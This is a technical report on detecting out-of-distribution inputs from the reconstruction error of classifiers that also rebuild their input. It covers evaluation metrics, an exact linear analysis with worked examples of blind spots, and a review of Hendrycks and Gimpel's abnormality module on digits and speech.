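# Reconstruction error as a sign of unfamiliar inputs in classifiers trained to reconstruct

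## Classifiers that also rebuild their input, and how a detector is judged

Reconstruction error is the distance between an input, such as an image, and the copy of it that a neural network builds from a compressed version. Researchers use it as one way to detect inputs unlike the network's training data. This is useful because an ordinary classifier has no "none of these" option and divides its probability among a fixed list of classes. A network with ten digit classes will label a photograph of a shoe as some digit, often with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier, and its average probability for the top class was 91%.

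An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. The hypothesis is that a classifier also trained to rebuild its input will rebuild OOD inputs poorly, so a large reconstruction error can be used to detect them.

### One encoder, two outputs

MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. A supervised autoencoder for MNIST has an encoder that turns the 784 pixel values into a much shorter list of numbers, the code. A classification head turns the code into ten probabilities, one per digit, and a decoder turns the same code back into 784 pixel values. *Supervised autoencoders* (Le, Patterson and White, 2018) studies this design. A plain autoencoder has the encoder and decoder but no classification head.

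Joint training adjusts all the parts together so as to make one quantity small:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,C(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2\,\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ training inputs, $y_i$ its label and $\hat{x}_i$ its reconstruction. $C$ is the classification loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the head assigns to the correct class. The squared distance is the reconstruction term, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to $C$. At $\lambda = 0$ the network is an ordinary classifier. As $\lambda$ grows, the encoder has to keep details that are not needed to predict the label, such as the slant of a 7 or the thickness of its stroke.

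Values of $\lambda$ are not directly comparable between papers. Some authors sum the squared differences over pixels and others average them, which changes the reconstruction term by a factor of 784 for MNIST. Le and colleagues put the weight on the classification loss instead. Their deep network did best on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a weight of 0.01 on classification and 1 on reconstruction. It did worse when the classification weight was smaller.

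Both they and Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016), in *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, wanted to build better classifiers, not to detect unfamiliar inputs. Zhang, Lee and Lee reasoned that an image holds far more information than its label, and that a network trained only to predict labels leaves most of that information unused. A decoder forces the code to retain that information. They attached decoders to VGGNet, a 16-layer classifier for the thousand categories of ImageNet, and its error rate fell from 29.05% to 27.39%.

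Le and colleagues treat the reconstruction term as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its training set. They proved that for a linear network, under several assumptions about the data, swapping one of $t$ training examples changes the prediction loss on a new input by an amount that shrinks like $1/t$. Such a network cannot do much worse on new data than on its training data. In experiments, accuracy on a small vowel-recognition dataset rose from 75% to 92% in one architecture, but the gains on MNIST were much smaller.

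The two papers do not quite agree about why the term helps. Zhang, Lee and Lee found that the decoder also lowered the error on training images, from 17.43% to 15.67%, which a regulariser does not normally do. They concluded that the term mostly helped training reach a better solution. For detection, this disagreement matters less than having a decoder that gives a reconstruction error for every input the classifier sees. Researchers still propose joint training for this purpose. *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection* (2026), for example, sums a classification loss, a reconstruction loss and an adversarial loss.

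### What counts as unfamiliar

An input may be OOD because it shows a new class. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a kangaroo in front of a self-driving car whose training data covered city streets. New classes are hardest to detect when they come from the same dataset as the familiar ones, because resolution, framing and style all match and only the content differs. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting those from new ones.

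Images from a different dataset usually differ in both content and style. Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, is a common test for networks trained on MNIST. Unlike an image of a new class, a corrupted image has familiar content, but blur, noise or darkness has altered its pixels. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls a change in content "semantic shift" and a change in appearance alone "covariate shift".

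Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag corrupted images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, counts a blurry dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still call it a dog. Hendrycks and Gimpel count speech with street noise behind it as OOD. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives a practical reason to flag such inputs too: a car's vision system may be trained on every kind of object on the road and still perform worse at night. The right response to a flagged input can also differ, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists denoising the input, discarding it and retraining the model. This report counts corrupted images as OOD, but a result on one kind of OOD input is weak evidence about the others.

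### From a score to an alarm

A detector needs a threshold above which it treats a reconstruction error as too high. The usual choice is the 95th percentile of the errors on a validation set of in-distribution inputs that were not used in training. With 1,000 validation images, 50 have errors above it. The detector flags any later input whose error exceeds the threshold, so it wrongly flags about 5% of familiar inputs, provided that they continue to resemble the validation set. This method doesn't show how many OOD inputs the detector will catch, because it uses none to set the threshold.

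Khoshsirat (2020), in *Quantifying Uncertainty from Different Sources in Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, trained an autoencoder on both losses and compared its error with a threshold in this way. The full system, which also includes an ensemble of classifiers, flagged 99.2% of unfamiliar Omniglot characters and 4% of familiar MNIST digits. When the familiar and unfamiliar images came from two sets of fifty CIFAR classes, it flagged 63.7% of the unfamiliar images and 37.6% of the familiar ones. Flagging images at random at that second rate would have caught 37.6% of the unfamiliar images, so the system did better than chance, but not by enough to be of much use.

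Pairs of numbers like these depend on the threshold. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher error than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three familiar images have errors of 1, 2 and 3, and two OOD images have errors of 2.5 and 4. The OOD image has the higher error in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a figure below 50% means that OOD inputs tend to get lower errors, and so look more normal, than familiar ones.

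The other common measure is FPR95, the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95%. Papers differ on which class they call "positive". If OOD inputs are positive, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs. If in-distribution inputs are positive, it is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is high enough to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

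FPR95 can differ greatly depending on which class counts as positive. If a network rebuilds nine in ten OOD inputs much worse than any familiar input, and the remaining tenth exactly as well as familiar inputs, its AUROC is 95%. With in-distribution as positive, its FPR95 is 9.5%, because 95% of the well-rebuilt tenth is accepted as familiar. With OOD as positive, the threshold has to drop until it catches half of that tenth, which also flags half of all familiar inputs, so FPR95 is 50%.

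Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, complain that papers in this field cite one another but switch between the two definitions of "positive" without explanation. The influential *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both treat in-distribution as positive. Zhang, Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues treat OOD as positive, which fits the usual sense of a positive as an alarm. From here on, "positive" means OOD unless the text says otherwise. The AUROC is the same under both definitions, as long as the sign of the score flips along with the label.

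The maximum softmax probability is a simpler alternative to scores that need a decoder. Softmax turns the head's raw outputs into probabilities, and a low probability for the top class suggests an OOD input. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score as the baseline in the same paper that describes an early experiment with an attached decoder. Its absolute values are misleading, but it often ranks inputs well. The digit classifier gave the random noise 91% confidence, but it gave real digits even more, so the score still separated the two with an AUROC of 90%. The baseline did worse when the unfamiliar data was similar to the familiar data. For a network that tagged parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC for detecting blog text was only 61%.

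Ten years on, *VOLTA* (2026) still calls the baseline a reference point, though one that scales poorly to large and difficult datasets, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares detectors for plant-disease classification against it. The baseline is also harder to beat than its simplicity suggests. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared roughly 40 methods, and none was best on every dataset. On ImageNet, the baseline reached an AUROC of 85% on easy OOD datasets and 76% on hard ones. The best method that needed no retraining reached 96% on the easy ones but only 78% on the hard ones.

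### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

AUROC and FPR95 don't account for how common OOD inputs are, which may matter most in practice. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of those while raising false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, a little under 2%.

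The general formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-generated images, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where precision is the share of alarms that are real, $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. For half the alarms in the example to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

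*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports this effect in one detector tested on three pools of data. In two of them, the target made up 100% and 82% of the items, and precision averaged about 95%. In the third, the target made up 10.5%, and precision was 18%, very close to what the formula predicts. Medical screening has the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on finding early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that AUROC does not reveal the burden of false alarms.

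A detector with a precision of 2% can still be useful. An input it flags is almost nineteen times as likely to be OOD as one picked at random. That may be enough if the next step is a quick second check, but probably not if it is to stop a machine or wake a doctor.

### The hypothesis

Reconstruction error should be higher for unfamiliar inputs because the code is too short to hold everything about an input. The encoder has to drop some details, and it learns which ones from familiar data. The decoder then fills in the missing details using regularities in that same data. If an input has different regularities, the encoder should drop details that the decoder cannot restore. The strong form of the hypothesis is that a decoder trained only on familiar data cannot rebuild unfamiliar data.

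The idea that reconstruction error reveals unfamiliar inputs combines the claim that OOD inputs have a higher error on average with the much stronger claim that their errors barely overlap with those of familiar inputs. A usable alarm depends on the stronger claim. Suppose both sets of errors follow bell curves of equal width, with the OOD average one standard deviation higher. The difference in averages would be obvious in any experiment of reasonable size, and the AUROC would be 76%. But a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch only about 26% of OOD inputs. To catch 95% of them at the same false alarm rate, the averages would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 99%. Papers in this literature often show a row of blurry reconstructions beside a row of sharp ones, which supports the claim about averages but provides almost no evidence about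 overlap.

The joint loss favours low error on familiar inputs but has no term that penalises low error on anything else, so a decoder that copied every image faithfully would satisfy it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, notes that expressive autoencoders can rebuild OOD inputs with low error, a failure known as outlier reconstruction. Work unrelated to detection had hinted at this in 2016. One of the decoders that Zhang, Lee and Lee built for ImageNet photographs also produced reasonable copies of cartoons, depth maps and screenshots of text, although it had never trained on pictures of those kinds. However, the encoder passed that decoder the positions of the strongest responses in each region as well as the code, which helped it rebuild the images.

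## A linear network solved exactly

In a linear network, the encoder, the classification head and the decoder each only multiply by a matrix. If both losses are squared errors, joint training has an exact solution, from which the reconstruction error of any input can be calculated. For most networks, the only way to find out how the decoder treats an unfamiliar input is to run the network on it.

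### Two losses as one regression

Let $x$ hold the $d$ values of an input and $y$ the $m$ values of its label, all with mean zero. (A ten-class label can be ten numbers, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, minus their averages.) The encoder, head and decoder are now matrices $F$, $W$ and $D$, and the code has $k$ numbers, with $k$ smaller than $d$. With a weight $a$ on the label, the joint loss is

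$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,a\,\lVert y - WFx\rVert^2 + \lVert x - DFx\rVert^2\,\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. This is the earlier joint loss divided by $\lambda$, so $a = 1/\lambda$, and the same network minimises both.

Squared errors simply add up, so the label and the input can form one long target, with one long matrix to predict it:

$$s = \begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{a}\,y\\ x\end{pmatrix},\qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{a}\,W\\ D\end{pmatrix},\qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - BFx\rVert^2$$

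The label is multiplied by $\sqrt{a}$ because squaring turns that factor into $a$. The network now only has to predict $s$ from $x$. It has to do this using only $k$ numbers computed from $x$, so the matrix $BF$ has rank at most $k$. Statisticians call this problem reduced-rank regression. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven (2026), in *On Reduced Rank Regression*, credit one form of the solution to Alan Izenman in 1975 and prove it for inputs and targets of any length, which matters here because the stacked target is always longer than the input.

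Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, give a recipe in three steps. Fit an ordinary least-squares regression with no limit on rank. Run principal component analysis (PCA) on its predictions, which finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Then project the predictions onto the top $k$ of those directions. The recipe works because the least-squares residual is uncorrelated with anything linear in $x$, so the loss splits in two:

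$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - \hat{s}\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{s} - BFx\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the least-squares prediction of $s$. The choice of code does not affect the first term, and PCA minimizes the second.

For the stacked target, the least-squares prediction of $x$ from $x$ is $x$ itself, and the prediction of the label is an ordinary regression on the input, $\hat{y} = Px$. Label noise that no linear function of the input can predict therefore raises the loss but does not change the code.

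If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the solution keeps the top $k$ eigenvectors of

$$H = C + a\,C^{1/2}P^{\top}P\,C^{1/2}$$

The first term measures how much the inputs vary in each direction, and the second measures how much each direction contributes to the predicted label. Helfrecht, Cersonsky and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Property Maps with Kernel Principal Covariates Regression*, derive the same matrix up to a constant factor. Their method, principal covariates regression, produces low-dimensional maps of materials that also predict their properties. At $a = 0$ the labels have no effect and the network performs PCA, while at the other extreme only the labels matter. *Principal Covariate Regression with Nuclear Norm Penalty* (2026) describes the same range with one parameter, $\alpha$, which runs from reduced-rank regression on the outcomes at 0 to PCA at 1.

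Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that, for linear networks whose target is as long as their input, this solution is the only minimum of the loss. Every other critical point is a saddle point, where some direction still leads downhill, so gradient descent has no worse local minimum to get stuck in. The solution is unique only up to a remixing of the code, because multiplying the encoder by any invertible matrix and undoing it in the decoder leaves every output the same. A single number in the code therefore need not correspond to a single direction. Training determines only the whole set of kept directions, and the reconstruction error depends only on that set.

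### What the error measures

Write $V$ for the matrix whose columns are the top $k$ eigenvectors of $H$. The reconstruction is then

$$\hat{x} = Rx,\qquad R = C^{1/2}\,VV^{\top}C^{-1/2}$$

Because the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $R$ applied twice is the same as $R$ applied once. So every input splits into a part that the network returns unchanged, $\hat{x}$, and a remainder $e = x - \hat{x}$ that it maps to zero. The squared reconstruction error is

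$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 = \lVert e\rVert^2$$

The reconstruction error is the squared length of the part of the input that lies outside the kept directions. When the kept directions are principal axes of the data, $\hat{x}$ and $e$ are perpendicular, and the error is the squared distance from the input to the subspace those directions span. Baldi and Hornik noted this for the plain linear autoencoder when explaining what the network does with a pattern it has never seen.

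When the label mixes several principal axes, the split is generally not perpendicular, as Helfrecht and colleagues point out. Suppose two independent inputs have variances 4 and 1, the label is their sum, $k = 1$ and $a$ is very large. The code is then the sum. The decoder assigns four fifths of it to input one and one fifth to input two, because input one varies four times as much. The input $(1, -1)$ has a code of zero and is reconstructed as $(0, 0)$, with a squared error of 2, although its squared distance from the line of possible reconstructions is only about 1.5. The error is still zero on that line and positive everywhere else, but it is no longer the shortest distance to the line. Ritchie, Balzano and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised PCA*, avoid this problem by forcing the kept directions to be perpendicular unit vectors and using the same ones to encode and decode, but they then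 generally have no formula for the solution and must search for it step by step.

### A worked example

Take three independent Gaussian inputs with mean zero and variances 4, 1 and 0.04, and let the label equal the second input. The covariance matrix is diagonal and the label involves only input two, so

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&1+a&0\\0&0&0.04\end{pmatrix}$$

With $k = 2$ the network keeps inputs one and two for every value of $a$, so the squared error is the square of input three. For familiar inputs, the error averages 0.04, and its 95th percentile, which serves as the detection threshold, is $0.04 \times 3.84$, or about 0.15.

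The OOD input $(0, 0, 3)$ has a third value 15 standard deviations from the mean. Its reconstruction error is 9, so the detector flags it easily. The input $(40, 0, 0)$ is further out, at 20 standard deviations, but it lies entirely along a direction the network keeps. The network therefore reconstructs it perfectly, its error is 0, and the detector scores it as more normal than almost every training input.

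With $k = 1$, the network can keep either input one or input two. If it keeps input one, it has no information about the label, which adds $a$ to the loss, and it cannot reconstruct inputs two and three, which adds 1.04. If it keeps input two, it predicts the label exactly but cannot reconstruct inputs one and three, so the loss is 4.04. The two losses are equal at $a = 3$, so the network keeps input one when $a$ is smaller and input two when $a$ is larger.

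| Network | Keeps | Average familiar error | Threshold | Error of (0, 0, 3) | Error of (40, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=2$, any $a$ | one and two | 0.04 | 0.15 | 9, caught | 0, missed |
| $k=1$, $a<3$ | one | 1.04 | 3.9 | 9, caught | 0, missed |
| $k=1$, $a>3$ | two | 4.04 | 15.4 | 9, missed | 1,600, caught |

The error of $(0, 0, 3)$ is 9 in all three networks, and only the threshold changes. When the network does not reconstruct input one, ordinary inputs have errors large enough that an error of 9 does not stand out.

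A single extreme input may be a poor guide to how well a detector does on a whole population. Suppose instead that a faulty sensor raises the variance of input three from 0.04 to 1 and leaves the other inputs unchanged. At a 5% false alarm rate, the network with $k = 2$ catches about 70% of the faulty readings. The network with $k = 1$ catches about 14% with a light label weight and about 6% with a heavy one, barely more than the 5% that flagging inputs at random would catch.

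The example also shows why the PCA step has to use the predictions, which reflect the fact that input one varies four times as much as input two. Wu and Pillow warn against keeping the $k$ largest components of the least-squares weights instead. In joint training, the weights that rebuild the input form an identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, so the slightest label weight would determine which input this shortcut keeps. It would keep input two even at $a = 0.01$.

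### Distance from a subspace, not from the data

The network reconstructs $(40, 0, 0)$ perfectly because the point lies in the kept subspace. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that, for PCA and linear autoencoders, any point in that subspace has zero error, however far it is from the training data. Their proof builds on a 1988 paper by Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp. PCA error is widely used, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls it the default reconstruction baseline.

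Reconstruction error can miss unfamiliar inputs along the direction that most affects the classifier's output. In the network with $k = 2$, the input $(0, 40, 0)$ also has an error of zero, and the head predicts a label of 40, far outside its training data. The unfamiliar input can still be detected from the code, because one of the code's values is 40 standard deviations from the mean, assuming that the code has not mixed the two inputs. A distance measure that allows for mixing would work just as well. Bouman and Heskes mention a 2018 proposal to take the distance of the code into account for this reason.

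The detector can also make the opposite mistake. It flags the input $(0, 0, 0.5)$, which has an error of 0.25, even though this input is closer to the average input in Euclidean distance than most training examples are. The input is 2.5 standard deviations from the average along the third coordinate, where the data barely varies. Whether the detector should flag it depends on what the third coordinate represents, which the error doesn't take into account.

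Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, solve the same joint loss, but with the weight on the reconstruction term instead of the label term. They show that the weight doesn't change which directions the network keeps if the top $k$ directions for rebuilding the inputs are also the top $k$ for predicting the labels. On the image datasets they tested, the two sets never matched exactly, but they came close for images without a background, even when the code was only a fifth as long as the input. The mismatch grew with more classes and with larger, more varied photographs.

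One of their experiments used TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. A classifier trained on images reduced to the high-variance directions that account for 90% of pixel variation reached 45% accuracy. Another, trained on only the low-variance directions that account for 20% of the variation, reached 55%. In terms of the worked example, the label of a natural photograph depends more on inputs two and three than on input one, so a short code must lose accuracy in either reconstruction or classification.

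If the network sacrifices reconstruction, its average error on familiar inputs cannot fall below that of PCA, which gives the lowest possible average error for a fixed $k$. Adding a label term can therefore only raise that error or leave it unchanged. A higher average usually brings a higher threshold, which makes small deviations in the directions that the network already discarded harder to detect. The effect on OOD inputs is mixed. In the example, raising $a$ above 3 hides $(0, 0, 3)$ but exposes $(40, 0, 0)$, because input one has become a discarded direction. A heavy label weight therefore moves the blind spot as well as raising the threshold, and which of these matters more depends on the OOD inputs.

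A longer code removes much of the conflict, just as $k = 2$ does in the example. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of deep autoencoders on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The networks in each pair were identical except that one also had a classification head. Both reconstructed training and test images equally well, but classification accuracy could range from 50% to almost 90% at the same reconstruction error. So adding a label term need not increase reconstruction error if the code has room for both kinds of direction. The experiment did not measure errors on OOD images, where two networks with equal errors on familiar data can still differ.

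### What theory promises about joint training

Le and colleagues' $1/t$ result applies to this same linear network with equal weights on the two losses, and their proof also covers label losses other than squared error. The result concerns uniform stability, which means that, with high probability, replacing one of the $t$ training examples changes the label loss on a new example by at most some amount $\delta$.

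The proof assumes that some small set of $n$ training inputs is representative, in the sense that almost any new input is approximately a weighted sum of them with modest weights. When the sum is exact, their bound simplifies to

$$\delta = \frac{2\,\kappa\, n\,\rho\,\sigma_p(\sigma_p+\sigma_r)}{c\,t}$$

Here $\rho$ caps the sum of the squared weights, and $\kappa$ relates reconstruction errors on the representative inputs to those on the whole training set. The constant $\sigma_r$ limits how steeply the reconstruction loss can change, and $\sigma_p$ limits how much the label loss can change for a given change in the reconstruction. The constant $c$ is the curvature of the reconstruction loss, which is 2 for squared error. None of these constants grows with $t$, so the bound shrinks like $1/t$.

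The reconstruction term has its effect through $c$ and $\sigma_p$. Many encoders may predict the labels equally well, and without a reconstruction term a single new example could make training switch from one to another. With the term, changing the encoder changes the reconstructions, which the curved loss penalises, and by assumption the label predictions can't change much unless the reconstructions do. The more familiar remedy, a penalty on large weights, gives the same $1/t$ rate but pulls all the weights towards zero. Le and colleagues argue that reconstruction should distort the solution less, because a code that is good for rebuilding inputs is likely to be good for predicting labels too. *Target-Embedding Autoencoders for Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) also uses a stability argument to bound the error of a prediction task with help from a reconstruction loss.

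A stable network can still be inaccurate. In the worked example with $k = 1$ and $a$ below 3, the network ignores the label and predicts roughly zero for every input. Replacing one training example would barely change it, so it is very stable but useless as a predictor. A reviewer of the paper by Le and colleagues similarly pointed out that the bound does not necessarily imply better performance, and added that reconstruction losses sometimes do harm, though researchers rarely document it.

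The paper's own experiments show a mild conflict between classification and reconstruction. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative sums and pass positive ones through) did worse with the reconstruction term than without it when the layer was small. It caught up once the layer was about half as long as the input, and ended up about two percentage points ahead. The linear solution would suggest this pattern, because only a short code forces a trade-off between the two tasks. The result also qualifies the paper's claim that the term never harms performance.

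The theorem does not help with OOD detection, because it bounds the label loss rather than the reconstruction error and covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. In the worked example, with $(2, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0.2)$ as representative inputs, the squared weights for a familiar input add up to about 3 on average. They add up to 225 for $(0, 0, 3)$ and 400 for $(40, 0, 0)$. Both totals are well beyond any cap that describes the familiar data, so the theorem does not distinguish the input that the detector catches from the one it misses.

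### What nonlinearity changes

The simplest change is to replace the squared label loss with the usual logarithmic classification loss. This loss is not a squared distance, so the label and the input no longer stack into one regression target. Ritchie and colleagues treat this case for a linear code, again by searching step by step. The two tasks still compete for $k$ directions, but the exact switch at $a = 3$ is specific to squared losses.

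If only the encoder is nonlinear, the linear decoder can still produce only points in a flat subspace of $k$ dimensions, whatever code it receives. The squared error of any input is therefore at least its squared distance from that subspace, so no encoder can give an input like $(0, 0, 3)$ a low error. An input in the subspace might still get a high error, since training doesn't determine which code a nonlinear encoder gives it. Balestriero and LeCun show that their linear analysis of training still applies to a sufficiently flexible encoder with a linear decoder.

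They show that with any other decoder, the analysis holds at the start of training. In their experiments, deep autoencoders learned the high-variance directions first and the low-variance ones far more slowly. If training stops early, the network may therefore behave as if its code were shorter, with higher errors on familiar inputs and a higher threshold.

A nonlinear decoder makes the larger difference, because its reconstructions can lie on a curved surface. Suppose all familiar inputs lie on a circle of radius 1. A linear network with $k = 1$ can keep only one axis, so its squared error on familiar inputs averages 0.5. The centre of the circle, which is unlike every training input, gets an error of 0. A nonlinear network could use the angle as its code and return the matching point on the circle. Familiar inputs would then have an error of 0, and the centre would have an error of 1 whatever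 angle the encoder gave it. The unfamiliar input would now have the larger error.

A trained network's average error is an unreliable guide to how much of such structure it has learned. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) proves that nonlinear autoencoders with a single hidden unit can recover hidden structure that PCA misses. In the same model, linear autoencoders miss that structure but reach a lower error on test data. A curved surface can also extend beyond the training data. Bouman and Heskes argue that ReLU networks can become linear again there, which lets the problem of $(40, 0, 0)$ return.

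## An early test: a decoder and a scorer attached to a classifier

In the paper that introduced the softmax baseline, Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to beat it with a decoder. They trained a small extra network, the abnormality module, which used the reconstruction error and other signals inside the classifier to judge whether an input was normal. They did not set a threshold on the error itself.

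### How the system works

A figure in the paper's appendix shows how the system processes a picture of a diamond. The classifier turns the picture into class probabilities, and the decoder produces a blurry copy of the diamond. The system subtracts the copy from the original and squares the difference at each pixel. The abnormality module, or scorer, then rates how normal the input is with a number between 0 and 1.

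In the notebook for the digit experiment, *MNIST Abnormality Module*, the classifier has three hidden layers of 256 units each. The decoder branches off after the second layer, compresses that layer's values into a code of 128 numbers and expands them back into 784 pixels. The scorer receives 1,050 numbers: the 784 squared differences between the input pixels and their reconstructions, the classifier's ten raw outputs before softmax, and the 256 values of the second hidden layer.

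The scorer gets the squared differences separately, not as a sum, so it can learn where in an image an error is suspicious. An error in a corner, where digits rarely have ink, could count for more than an equally large error along a stroke.

### What was trained when

The paper's account of the training order is confusing. Hendrycks and Gimpel write that they start by training a normal classifier and append a decoder, which suggests that they finished the classifier first. They then write that they trained "the decoder and scorer" jointly on in-distribution examples, although a scorer trained only on normal inputs can't learn to recognise abnormal ones. Next, they freeze the layers shown in blue in the figure and train the red ones on clean and noised examples. The figure's caption confirms that only the red layers learn from abnormal data, but it doesn't specify whether they trained the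 classifier and decoder together.

The code settles this. The classifier and decoder train together for 30 passes through the data, on the loss

$$L = 0.9\,C + 0.1\cdot\frac{1}{784}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

averaged over the training images. In the earlier notation, which sums over pixels, this is joint training with $\lambda$ of about 0.00014. All of those weights then stay fixed while the scorer trains for 15 more passes. The "scorer" in the confusing sentence is therefore probably the part of the classifier that scores the classes.

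Each batch for the abnormality module has 128 images, of which 42 are clean, 43 have added Gaussian noise, and 21 are blurred. The other 22 are digits rotated by 90 degrees, except for zeros, which get noise instead because a rotated zero still looks like a zero. Half of the clean images come from a validation set that the classifier and decoder never trained on. This is sensible because networks tend to reconstruct their own training images slightly better than new ones, so the scorer might otherwise learn too low a level of error for clean images.

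### Results on digits

On MNIST, the average AUROC over five OOD datasets rose from 93% with the maximum softmax probability to 100% with the module. The largest gains were on Gaussian noise, from 88% to 100%, and on notMNIST, a set of letters in printed typefaces, from 87% to 99.99%. The module's lowest score was 99.6%, on Omniglot.

These figures exclude the familiar digits that the classifier got wrong. No real system could do this, but including those digits makes little difference. The module's score on Omniglot falls by only 0.1 points.

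If the system flags every image with a score below 0.5, it wrongly flags 1.07% of familiar test digits. If 1 in 1,000 inputs were OOD, a little under 9% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every OOD input.

### Unfamiliar speech that does not confuse the classifier

The speech experiment is more informative. It uses TIMIT, a collection of recorded English sentences with every speech sound labeled. The classifier has three layers of 1,024 units. It takes 11 consecutive frames (short slices of a recording) and classifies the speech sound in the middle one. To train the scorer, Hendrycks and Gimpel added synthetic noise to the recordings at various volumes. They used white, pink and brown noise, which differ in how quickly their power falls at higher frequencies. For the test, they mixed in real background noise from eight settings, such as airports and restaurants, and added a set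 of Chinese recordings.

The background noise barely raised the classifier's error rate, from 29.69% on clean frames to 30.43% on noisy ones. The softmax baseline averaged an AUROC of 80% on the nine test sets, compared with 97% for the module.

Elsewhere in the paper, the baseline does far better on the same eight kinds of noise with a different speech recogniser, a recurrent network that turns a recording into a sequence of sounds. The noise more than doubled that network's errors, measured by the edits needed to correct its output.

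| OOD speech | Softmax, recurrent network | Softmax, frame classifier | Module, frame classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 99 | 75 | 100 |
| Babble | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Car | 98 | 70 | 98 |
| Exhibition | 100 | 91 | 98 |
| Restaurant | 98 | 68 | 95 |
| Subway | 100 | 76 | 96 |
| Street | 100 | 89 | 98 |
| Train | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Chinese speech | 85 | 79 | 90 |

*AUROC in percent.*

Neither network had trained on restaurant noise, but the baseline scored 98% with the network that the noise confused and 68% with the other. The maximum softmax probability measures only a classifier's confidence, and an OOD input can leave both confidence and accuracy about the same.

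Reconstruction error could help detect unfamiliar inputs that the predicted label does not reveal. In the linear network with $k = 2$, the input $(0, 0, 3)$ gets the same predicted label as an average input, but its reconstruction error is 9. Something similar may happen with speech. If the encoder ignores background noise, the decoder will rebuild something close to clean speech, and the difference between the input and its reconstruction will contain the noise. The classifier's robustness to noise would then make the error large. This is only a plausible explanation, since the paper reports no reconstruction errors for the noisy frames.

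Most of these alarms are false by the standard that the OpenOOD benchmark applies to blurry dogs. But Hendrycks and Gimpel think it may be important to know that an input is OOD even if it does not greatly confuse the network. The best argument for their view is that the 30.43% error rate could only be measured because the test recordings had labels. Someone running the recogniser in a real restaurant has no labels, and knows only that the 29.69% figure comes from quieter recordings. Still, rejecting every noisy frame would throw away output that is almost as good as usual, so the alarm is better used to prompt a check.

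### Did reconstruction produce the gain?

The results do not show how much of the improvement came from reconstruction error, because the module also combines many numbers and has trained on thousands of corrupted examples. The baseline is a single number from a network that has never trained on an abnormal input.

Even without a decoder, the scorer would have more information than the baseline. Softmax discards the overall level of the raw outputs, so adding 5 to all ten of them leaves every probability unchanged. If unfamiliar images tend to make all ten outputs low, a scorer can learn this from the outputs alone. It can also look for patterns in the hidden layer's 256 values.

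The corrupted training examples also resemble some of the test data. The noise added to training digits has a standard deviation between 0.9 and 1.2, on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, so it largely obscures the digit. The Gaussian test images are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a perfect score on them is unsurprising. The turned digits resemble Omniglot characters, since both are pen strokes that mostly do not form an upright digit.

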